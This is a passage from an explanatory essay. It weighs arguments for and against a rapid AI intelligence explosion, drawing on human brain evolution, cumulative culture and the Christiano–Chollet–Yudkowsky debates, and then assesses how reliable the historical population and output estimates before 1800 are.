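Growth would then accelerate whenever γ was larger than β, even if the number of researchers never changed. For people, γ has been close to zero, so we can learn almost nothing from history about what it would be for machines. How large γ would have to be depends on β, and estimates of β vary widely. A 1% improvement in technology would have to make each researcher more than 3% more productive if β is 3, the estimate for the American economy, but only more than 0.2% more productive if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips.

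### The argument from the ape brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, makes the fixed human brain central to his case for an intelligence explosion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that farming, science and computers brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could improve itself in these ways, so he thinks its progress should be much faster than ours has been.

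Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer speeds, which for a long time doubled about every 18 months while the researchers' brains stayed the same. If the researchers had been running on those computers, the first doubling would have taken 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speeds would have become infinite after 36 months. He takes this only as a sign that research would go much faster if the researchers sped up along with their machines, and doesn't believe the figure itself.

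His evidence about better brains comes from an earlier period, when brains did change. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference between the two species lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. By his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. It should have slowed down if each improvement had been much harder than the last.

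Those species names are arbitrary markers, as Yudkowsky admits, and natural selection on intelligence probably grew stronger over time. His argument from the brain's energy use is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation let it do the same thinking with less tissue, the brain could have shrunk and left more energy for, say, the immune system. But brains kept growing, so better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, cheaper light can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

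He also uses a standard result from genetics. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N animals, then:

**chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s**

**generations needed ≈ 2 · ln(N) / s**

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and doing so takes 768 generations, or about 19,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the spread takes about 190,000 years. The brain's evolution clearly didn't slow almost to a stop, as it would have if successive improvements had brought rapidly shrinking benefits.

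Brain size increased fourfold between apes and people, which is a strong argument against the view that every equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. Such a rule might have required a hundredfold increase. The argument is weaker as evidence about general reasoning ability, because natural selection rewards offspring, not intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that if people compete to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a small mental advantage can bring a disproportionate reward. Culture may have had the same effect, since a brain that learns well from others becomes more valuable as there is more to learn. Brains could then have kept growing even if pure reasoning ability brought smaller and smaller benefits.

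We can only observe a planet where intelligence did evolve, but this probably doesn't affect what we can infer from how long the human brain took to evolve. It would matter if intelligence required several very unlikely steps, as in Carter's model. On the few planets where all the steps happened, they would be spread roughly evenly through the planet's history, however much they differed in difficulty, so we couldn't infer how hard a step was from how long it took. But on a planet as old as the Earth, such steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, and two of them in the last five million years would be a strange coincidence.

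Even if brains did improve without much resistance, engineers might find the same improvements difficult. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely, because engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't. Animals almost never evolved freely turning wheels, for example, because a partly evolved wheel is useless. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This assumes that AI improves in roughly the order that brains did, which is doubtful because chess programs had already beaten the best human players without passing through a stage comparable to *Homo erectus*.

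### Explorers who starved among well-fed foragers

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) argues that human power comes from what he calls collective brains, groups whose members learn from one another over many generations. People live in an immense range of habitats with few genetic adaptations to any of them. The usual explanation is that they are clever enough to work out how to survive, but Henrich argues that they mostly aren't and depend on what their group has learned.

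His best-known evidence is what happened to European explorers who got stuck. In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic to look for the North-West Passage. He had years' worth of food, fuel, insulation and a well-stocked library, according to *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2018 review on the economist John Kay's website. The ice trapped the expedition, and Franklin and more than a hundred men died in a region where Inuit had lived for many generations. Roald Amundsen survived two winters in the same area from 1903, after learning from the local Netsilik people how to dress and travel.

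Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1861 and ran out of food at Cooper's Creek on the way back. They couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish, and the explorers saw them making flour from nardoo, a fern. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safe. The explorers copied only part of the method, so they wasted away even though they ate plenty of nardoo. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King joined the Yandruwandha and survived.

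Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Henrich describes such men as starving "in the middle of endless plenty". They had ordinary human intelligence and every reason to use it, but it didn't replace the knowledge that local people had built up over generations. The Yandruwandha only had to copy a recipe that worked, and didn't need to know about vitamins to do so.

The Australian case is more convincing than the Arctic one. A hundred sailors in one place needed far more game than a small Inuit band, so they might have starved even with the right skills. Lost explorers also become famous partly because they died, so the sample is biased.

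The main limitation of the forager comparison is that the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain. Their stories show how much culture adds to what a human brain can do, but not how much a better brain would improve culture. A troop of chimpanzees at Cooper's Creek would never have worked out how to prepare nardoo safely, however many generations they had, because their brains can't accumulate culture as human brains do.

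Yudkowsky recognizes that Henrich's kind of explanation weakens his own, since the more of our success we credit to shared knowledge, the less we can credit to the individual brain. Speech and writing might also have been gains that a species can make only once. If total achievement depends on how well minds can build on each other's work, going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit, and going from a little to perfect sharing might add much less. In that case, a species that already shares knowledge, as ours does, couldn't expect a second jump of the same size.

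He answers that we may have barely crossed it. People share knowledge slowly, through talk and text, and every child starts again from nothing. He asks what would happen if we could copy Einstein a thousand times and let the copies pass complete skills to one another directly. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than we would expect from a one-time threshold at speech or writing. This is a fair argument against assuming that culture has no large gains left, but it supports a different claim from the one he started with, because better sharing is better culture, and an AI could benefit from it without being any smarter than we are.

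### When culture began to accumulate

Many animals have traditions, so culture by itself can't be what sets humans apart. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes *cumulative* culture, in which each generation adds to what the previous one did until people rely on techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect.

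Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) tried to date the beginning of cumulative culture in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*. They measured the complexity of the sequences of steps toolmakers followed at sites spanning that period. For comparison, they used the tools of other primates and stone-working experiments to estimate how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture. The ancient tools became clearly more complex than that only after about 600,000 years ago.

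Other work points to a similar period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began to make stone tools that are very hard to learn to make by watching, and to glue stone points onto wooden shafts. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of a site in Israel, finds signs of a ratchet in handaxes from near the end of the Acheulian.

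Counting steps improves on some earlier evidence. *Complexity and technological evolution* objects that researchers have often inferred rising complexity from studies that didn't measure it, such as counts of "outstanding contributions" to science, which have much the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones. But the new method can't count steps for baskets, ropes and wooden tools that have rotted away, as most have, so cumulative culture may have begun earlier in materials that left no trace.

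If the date is about right, ancestral humans made stone tools for more than two million years before culture began to accumulate noticeably. They don't seem to have kept losing the skill in that time. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied dated African sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread stone industry, and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make tools. So passing on a technique is not enough to make culture accumulate. Something else had to change, and a better brain is an obvious candidate because brains were growing throughout this period.

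A better brain doesn't explain the later speed-up so well. Handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and tools then changed much faster. *The acheulean handaxe* considers the theory that the brain improved, perhaps through better working memory. If this happened about 100,000 years ago, it could explain the signs of modern behaviour at African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago. But those signs vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and came back later, which is odd if the improvement was permanent. Population could rise and fall in that way, and some researchers have looked for a link between population size and tool complexity.

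It may be impossible to separate the effects of brains from those of culture. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that our ancestors kept evolving for some ten thousand generations in a world already shaped by culture. Human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, for example, but this could just as easily be a result of cumulative culture as its cause. The step from apes to humans therefore combines at least two changes, and Yudkowsky needs to show how much of it came from changes in the brain.

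### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano denies that we can learn much about AI from the step from apes to humans. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, argues that natural selection didn't strongly favour the relevant skills until late. How many offspring a chimpanzee has depends very little on designing tools, doing science or learning from earlier generations. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at all of these, but selection would have favoured those changes only weakly.

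Once such skills became advantageous, selection could improve them quickly, so progress looked sudden because it started late. Evolution also doesn't select traits for their future benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits everyone. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. They will make simple improvements as these become possible, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise without a comparable jump, though still much faster than most economists would predict.

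The argument requires that some fairly simple changes would have made apes much better at culture, and that AI developers will not overlook similar changes to their own systems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives rough probabilities of 50% for the first claim and 30% for the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, though these figures are one writer's judgement rather than measurements.

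Culture may not have been much use to apes. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt on average. At 95% it comes on the twentieth, and at 99% on the hundredth. Slightly better memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture much more valuable, and the same might happen with AI even if its developers had been aiming at usefulness all along. Language also requires listeners who can trust what they hear, which makes it harder for natural selection to start favoring it. But apes do help one another in other ways, so the need for trust can't be an insurmountable obstacle.

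On the second point, researchers do miss things. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. Developers also don't design modern AI systems in detail. They choose a task and a training method, and an automatic process finds the settings. That process could produce a useful ability that nobody was looking for. When developers train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skill carries over, the process is a little like evolution.

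Christiano's argument still makes the ape comparison much weaker evidence for a sudden jump. It doesn't affect the more modest claim that a fairly small change to a brain can enable abilities its owner's ancestors never used, such as algebra. That claim is compatible with gradual progress, because developers could find many such changes one at a time.

### Has civilisation already tried this?

In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet gave a different argument against the idea. He holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Civilisation uses these to build better ones, so he argues that it has already been improving itself for thousands of years without an explosion.

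Yudkowsky answered within days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which goes through the essay passage by passage. In the essay, Chollet argues that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have known a language of perhaps 5,000 words. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain but a human body and upbringing would achieve about as much as a smart person does now. He also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the world's great problems, and that mostly they aren't.

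Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ too little to test this. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain a hundred times larger than average or one that ran a million times faster. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude that no ape would walk on the Moon. This reply succeeds because Chollet's argument has the same fixed-brain problem. He draws a conclusion about much greater intelligence from people who all have roughly the same amount.

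Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became far better than any person. It did not need the knowledge that human players had built up over centuries through cumulative culture. But Go has simple and complete rules, so a program can play millions of games in a short time. Mathematics and programming are similar because a computer can check an answer quickly, but finding out whether nardoo is safe to eat takes weeks and requires a person to eat it.

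The two also disagree about the record. Chollet says science has progressed at a linear pace although the resources going into it have grown exponentially. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he treats the rising number of papers as a measure of what science consumes, not of what it achieves. He expects any self-improving system to behave like this, because when one part improves, another starts to hold the system back.

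Yudkowsky calls the general rule false, since the world economy has grown exponentially despite being full of bottlenecks. He grants that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear, and blames bureaucracy for it. Philippon's linear trends and the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured support Chollet on the last century or so. But Chollet is plainly wrong about the last ten thousand years, because the growth rate rose about fiftyfold between farming and industry, which is hard to describe as linear progress.

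Either way, civilisation advanced without any improvement in people's brains. Chollet says this made no difference because brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers and experiments stayed the same, progress would speed up about fiftyfold, whereas making the computers a thousand times faster would speed it up fivefold at most. In the ideas equation, a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold increase in research effort corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. His guess allows for substantial bottlenecks but still implies an enormous speed-up. To support his claim, Chollet would need to show that the gain from faster thinking is close to zero.

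### An AI that starts with the library

Foragers' children spent years learning part of what their elders knew. Before it does any work, an AI system can be trained on a large part of what humanity has written down. The four positions imply different things about what follows.

Henrich's account implies that an AI trained on human writing would gain a lot at first, because human power comes from culture and no person has ever absorbed so much of it. After that, the AI would have to make new knowledge as human groups do, by trying variations and copying the ones that work. Many copies of the AI that shared what they learned would get much further than one brilliant machine. The AI would also lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, which for most of history included recipes like the one for nardoo.

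Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar premises. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas.) When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only their genes are passed on. Human progress sped up when people began to pass on much of what they learned. Developers already pass accumulated learning on to AI systems, so Pope sees no equally large loss left to fix. Yudkowsky's example of a thousand linked Einsteins suggests a natural objection. If everything one copy learned at work passed to every other copy, AI would make the same kind of gain that culture brought to humans, and possibly a large one.

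Chollet's view implies the least change. An AI that has read everything would help civilisation advance at something like the present pace, because people can already look things up and the AI would still depend on the same laboratories, tools and institutions. On Christiano's view, each generation of AI makes better use of accumulated human knowledge than the last, and because developers have wanted this from the beginning, the benefit doesn't arrive all at once. Yudkowsky expects that knowledge to matter mainly as a head start. He expects explosive progress when the AI can improve its own way of thinking, and he thinks AlphaGo Zero suggests that it may not need human knowledge for long.

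Unlike history, AI lets us hold culture fixed and vary the learner, because developers can train better and worse designs on the same text. If Chollet were right that surroundings set the limit on intelligence, better designs should make little difference once a system had learned from that text. Successive AI systems have become far more capable while learning from much the same written record. That counts against the strict version of his claim, although later systems have also had far more practice at solving problems, a kind of experience the written record doesn't contain.

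## How reliable the growth estimates before 1800 are

If growth accelerated smoothly, the growth rate should have kept rising between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, but if history consists of separate growth modes, the rate should have stayed roughly constant and then jumped. Accurate world population figures for 5000 BC to AD 1700 would help a lot in telling which happened, but the figures economists use for most of that period are close to guesswork.

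### One atlas behind most of the figures

Many of the ancient population figures come from a single book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The two men were frank about their evidence: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer drew on the atlas for his million-year population series, along with older estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey and modern figures from the United Nations.

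Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones got their numbers. They often projected backwards from a country's first census, but without records of births and deaths they seem to have just picked a round growth rate. In 35% of countries, their atlas has the population doubling between AD 1 and 1000. If a country had no evidence at all, they sometimes based its population on a neighbour's. Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. They also estimated populations from how many people a region's type of economy could probably feed. Economic growth estimates that use these populations therefore partly reflect what McEvedy and Jones believed about the economy.

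Their world total for AD 1 matters most for the question of acceleration. They put it 100 million below the total for AD 1000, and defended this by saying it better fitted the rising curve they thought population had followed. A low figure for AD 1 makes growth before that date look slower and growth after it look faster. Kremer was right that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he was looking for, but if the AD 1 figure is wrong, the error isn't random.

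The atlas can be badly wrong even for a well-documented country. Guinnane compares its growth rates for England and Wales with those of the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who worked back from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration.

| Period | Growth a year in the atlas | Growth a year from births and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
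| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

The atlas has growth gradually slowing down. In the reconstruction, the population grew quickly, shrank a little and then grew again.

### Estimates of world output

DeLong's estimates of world output, which Hanson used to fit his growth modes, add further guesswork. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (2014) reprints his explanation of the method. He multiplied Kremer's populations by income per person. For dates before 1820 he had to infer income, writing that without data "we can make data up out of thin air". Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in the distant past.

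He did have a check on the general level of income. Skeletons show that men in farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today, so most people were certainly poor and badly fed. But we can't work out from heights how much incomes changed from one millennium to the next.

DeLong's income estimates rise whenever population growth does, so any acceleration in Kremer's population estimates becomes a slightly larger one in DeLong's estimates of output. His series therefore can't independently confirm that growth accelerated. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used the series to estimate how growth depends on the size of the economy, and its result is equivalent to a value between 0.5 and 0.75 for Roodman's exponent B. It called DeLong's figures plausible but hadn't analysed them in depth.

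The economist Angus Maddison's population figures for years before 1500 mostly repeat the atlas's. Guinnane found that Maddison changed 23% of the atlas's country populations for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Maddison preferred the atlas's African figures to older ones because it "assumed a more dynamic growth process", though he had no separate evidence of such growth. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies DeLong's and Maddison's as the only long-run estimates of world economic growth that come close to best practice. These two main series therefore share much of their ancient population data.

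Better records of the ancient world may not exist. According to Asterisk's *GDP*, the Romans had nothing like a statistics office, and nobody tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the seventeenth century. The Romans did hold censuses, but Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* reports that serious estimates of the empire's population under Augustus, based on surviving census figures, differ by a factor of three. For the Americas in 1492, estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

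DeLong found that most published estimates of ancient world population agree, but he warned that this doesn't make them correct. He mentions one exception, an estimate for around 5000 BC that is about eight times the usual figure. Kremer has 5 million people at that date, so the outlier implies some 40 million. The outlier may well be wrong, but using it turns a large acceleration into a slowdown. With Kremer's figure, average growth rises from 0.0045% a year in the five thousand years before 5000 BC to 0.071% in the five thousand years after. With the outlier, it falls from 0.046% to 0.029%.

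### Garfinkel's test

Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examines whether such data support the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

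He then analysed the old figures anyway, to find out what they would imply if they were right. He fitted this equation to population data from 10,000 BC onwards:

**growth rate of population = a · P^b**

P is population, a only sets the scale, and b works like the exponent B in Roodman's model, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 gives Kremer's simple model. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. As he added later dates one at a time, his estimate of b didn't become significantly greater than zero until the data reached about 1750.

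When he gave more weight to longer periods, b was significantly above zero at most dates, but this depended mainly on the slow growth from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that period, b was again not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's own population estimates, most of which Jones reproduces, show why.

| Period | Population at the start | Average growth a year |
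|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.058% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.044% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.094% |

Growth sped up enormously as farming spread, and reached its highest rate in the last thousand years BC. It was slower for the next 1,500 years, although there were several times as many people.

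This is a problem for a smooth hyperbola, but Garfinkel's range for b is too wide to rule out acceleration. Kremer's population estimates rise about 106-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1500. Over that time, the growth rate would have risen about tenfold if b were 0.5 and fallen by about 60% if b were −0.2.

Including the years after 1750 makes b clearly positive, but Garfinkel argues that this doesn't show that growth sped up gradually. The regression would also give a positive b if population had not grown at all until 1700 and then grown by a steady 2% a year. A positive b shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which everybody already accepts.

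Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He puts more weight on his conclusion that nobody knows much about growth before modern times.

### Counting dated remains

Archaeology provides some evidence that doesn't come from the atlas. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, seeds and bones. If a region has three times as many dated remains from 3000 BC as from 4000 BC, it may have had three times as many people.

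Older remains have had more time to rot or wash away, so researchers have to correct for the losses. A mistake in the correction can easily make a population appear to grow when it didn't. If half of all remains vanished every 2,000 years, then without a correction, a constant population would appear to grow by 0.035% a year, which is close to the average rate in Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to AD 1.

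Most of Garfinkel's regional graphs show a large, concentrated burst of population growth, and many show a flat or falling population afterwards. Archaeologists often link the burst to the beginning of intensive farming. In the few thousand years around it, the population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from AD 1 to 1500. If so, growth at that rate had happened before the Christian era. But Garfinkel relied on published graphs and didn't run a proper statistical analysis of the data. He gives about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon counts are useless for this question, and says another researcher, Alex Lintz, was working on a more rigorous study.

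Christiano, who discussed the review with Garfinkel, trusts the counts even less. People who take up farming change where they live and what they leave behind, so the number of remains per person may change just when the population does. He also noticed that the bursts of growth come at different times in different places. Random growth would produce such bursts too, and anyone looking back could label the start of each one a revolution. Garfinkel replied that intensive farming began at different times in different regions, but he admitted he didn't know whether archaeologists identify intensive farming separately or infer it from population growth.

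Genetic evidence is less reliable, because it is used to estimate "effective population size", which depends on how much genetic variety a population has kept. If one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies, the total population can rise while the effective size falls. When a commenter pointed this out, Garfinkel agreed that such data probably can't show how total population grew. This also weakens the case for Hanson's hunting mode, whose earliest population estimate relies on genetic evidence.

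### Roodman's reply

Roodman objected that Garfinkel often tested whether b was 1, even though growth accelerates whenever b is above zero. Evidence that b is below 1 therefore counts against Kremer's simple model but not against acceleration in general. Roodman's own estimate of b for world output is 0.55.

Garfinkel accepted this. He had started by testing whether b was 1 and had only partly rewritten the review. He then suggested a fairer standard, that accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 should give an estimate of b not significantly below 0.5. His range for the existing data only just reaches 0.5.

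Roodman's other objection was that the review has no explicit account of error. Any curve can fit any data if the errors can take any values, so a proper test has to state in advance what the errors should look like. For example, if a curve levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising, all the later errors have the same sign, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer checked his errors for independence, but neither Garfinkel nor Hanson set out a full statistical model.

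This criticism of comparing curves by eye is fair, but it is less useful for the ancient world, where the errors in the data may be larger than the differences between the curves. When the data are this bad, Garfinkel gives little weight to any result that depends on the choice of error model, and Roodman himself isn't sure that advanced mathematics helps much.

Roodman also concedes that his smooth model makes the high output of 1820 look unlikely, and that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. He puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he wants a theory that explains the episodes. A sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that industry already existed on a tiny scale 12,000 years ago and took all that time to become noticeable.

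### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that the population data for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but he thought this should change people's minds only a little. He was less impressed by a good fit from three exponential modes than by an equally good fit from one accelerating curve with random shocks, because the modes have more adjustable parameters.

He also argued that the modes fit worst in the period with the best data. After 1500, growth rose over several centuries, which looks more like continuous acceleration than a sudden switch between two fixed rates. Garfinkel answered that a transition could take a few hundred years and didn't have to follow Hanson's formula. The period also began with the unusual arrival of new crops, maize and potatoes from the Americas, which let farmers in Europe and China feed more people. That could have raised population growth for a while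 without any wider acceleration in technology.

Christiano and Garfinkel weight the historical data differently. Christiano measures time in doublings of output, so he learns more from a century in which the economy doubled twice than from a millennium in which it hardly grew. By this measure, the farming era before 1500 provides only about a third of the evidence. Garfinkel's main regression gave each data point equal weight, however little the economy grew in the period it covers. He was mostly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, and the centuries before the Revolution matter most for that test.

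Garfinkel is sympathetic to a single transition more because of economic history than because of his regressions. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which limited how much each person could use, whereas industrial societies had coal. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that cheap coal made them worth running. Christiano replied that many differences between farming and industry make a sudden change harder to explain, because they would all have to arise together. Allen's account gives a reason why several of them might have.

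Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about forecasting than their argument suggests. Christiano concludes "maybe, maybe not" from history, which he considers a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than enthusiasts claim, but he says if growth has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation should give more than a 50% chance of at least one more jump.

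### How much depends on the year AD 1

Christiano's clearest argument for acceleration is a short calculation. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. The previous 10,000 years contain 5.88 periods of that length, so growth at the same rate would have multiplied the economy by:

**5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000**

If population had grown that fast, the 170 million people of AD 1 would have descended from a world population of about 13,000 in 10,000 BC. There were certainly more people than that in 10,000 BC, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

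Kremer's population figures grow less than fivefold, though. They rise 4.2-fold, from 170 million in AD 1 to 720 million in 1750, and much of that growth came after 1500. Christiano says the comparison should stop around 1500, because anyone who believes in a separate industrial transition would date its start to about then. He calculates that if the world grew only twofold by 1500, the same rate implies about hundredfold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more believable.

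The table repeats the calculation for different populations in AD 1, keeping Kremer's 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth from AD 1 to 1500 | Earlier growth if the rate had been the same | Earlier growth from 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 5-fold | about 46,000-fold | 21-fold |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 2.5-fold | about 450-fold | 43-fold |
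| 213 million | 2-fold | about 100-fold | 53-fold |
| 231 million | 1.8-fold | 58-fold | 58-fold |
| 265 million | 1.6-fold | about 23-fold | 66-fold |

If the last two columns are equal, growth was equally fast before and after AD 1. This happens if the population in AD 1 was 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's figure. If it was 265 million, which is his figure for the year 1000, growth was faster before AD 1. The result therefore depends largely on how far below the population of AD 1000 McEvedy and Jones chose to put the population of AD 1.

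An error of 36% is small compared with the threefold disagreement about the Roman Empire. Christiano accepts that the figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Because an error that large could go in either direction, the comparison can't show whether growth accelerated or stayed steady.

### When growth began in England

England has much better records than the world as a whole, including wages from the thirteenth century onwards. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used these records to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. They had to separate the effects of better technology from those of plague, because wages also rise when fewer people work the same land.

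They measured this effect with the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to technology. From the change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, they got a simple rule:

**productivity is proportional to real wage × population^0.7**

If productivity stays constant, wages rise by 62% when the population halves. This describes England quite well until the early seventeenth century. Wages rose as plague reduced the population and fell as it recovered, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. After that, wages and population rose together, which could happen only if productivity was rising too.

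In Bouscasse and colleagues' fuller model, which allows for investment and for the declining importance of land, productivity didn't grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They still dated the start of growth to 1600 in the version published in 2025. Their simpler model gives the same date but puts growth after 1810 at 19% a decade, because it counts the switch from land to coal as productivity growth.

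This is weaker evidence for a late transition over a long acceleration than it first appears. Kremer's populations imply productivity growth of only about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the margin of error of the English estimate. At that rate, productivity would have risen by about 15% in 350 years. England was also a small part of the world, and Kremer's theory concerns everyone who could share ideas.

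The change around 1600 is harder for Kremer to explain. Growth rose fivefold, from 0.4% to 2% a decade, while world population grew far less than that in the sixteenth century. An advocate of smooth acceleration has to attribute England's faster growth to local luck. But the increase also came two centuries before steam power became important, so the transition wasn't a single jump in 1800. The estimates can't show whether growth rose gradually between 1600 and 1800, because the model used to produce them allows only one change in the average growth rate before 1810.

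Other economists have questioned the assumptions. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, thinks the result largely confirms the economic historian Gregory Clark's date of the 1630s or 1640s, but asks whether labour markets can be assumed to be competitive so early. If employers could once hold wages down and gradually lost that power, rising wages would look like rising productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened too slowly to bias the estimates much. The Hoover Institution's *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (2023) also raises the difference between London and the rest of England.

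Even for England, specialists' estimates of growth differ widely. Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% over the same period. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who estimated output directly, found slow but steady growth in income per person from 1270. Since researchers disagree this much about England, which has six centuries of wage records, world estimates for 3000 BC are weak evidence.

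### What data would settle it

Better population figures for about 4000 BC, AD 1 and 1500 would be the most useful, because all three dates fall after farming began, so its start would no longer dominate the comparison. On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, growth should have been roughly three times as fast between AD 1 and 1500 as in the previous four thousand years, since the typical population was about eight times as large. If farming was a single growth mode, the rate should have been the same in both periods. In Kremer's figures, growth was about a quarter slower in the later period, but they are too unreliable to count for much. The population in AD 1 would have to be about 48 million instead of 170 million to match the smooth curve, with the other two figures unchanged.

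Even perfect figures for those three dates might not be enough to establish a general pattern, because plagues and wars could have slowed growth for centuries. Separate long series for several regions would help distinguish such bad luck from the pattern. Christiano thinks that China's population series is the only existing one that is informative on its own, and that it is compatible with continuous acceleration if you allow for noise.

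Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Roodman notes in his article for Open Philanthropy, so archaeologists could also check whether the number of radiocarbon-dated remains rises and falls with the recorded population. Christiano expects this method to fail where people were changing how they lived. If it worked in such places, researchers could trust it further back in time.

Wage and population records from other countries could show whether England was typical, but the estimates would need to be more precise than the English ones, which can't distinguish zero growth from 0.4% a decade. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* uses detailed biographical data to fill gaps in the income record and gives a margin of error for each estimate. McEvedy and Jones gave none, and readers often treated their rough guesses as measurements.

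## Whether larger and more advanced societies progressed faster

World totals for the ancient past are too rough to show whether growth sped up, but comparing separate societies requires much less precision. In 1500, the Aztecs had cities while Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering, a difference that is clear without exact growth rates. If societies that had no contact with each other began with similar technology, the ones that ended up ahead must have progressed faster on average.

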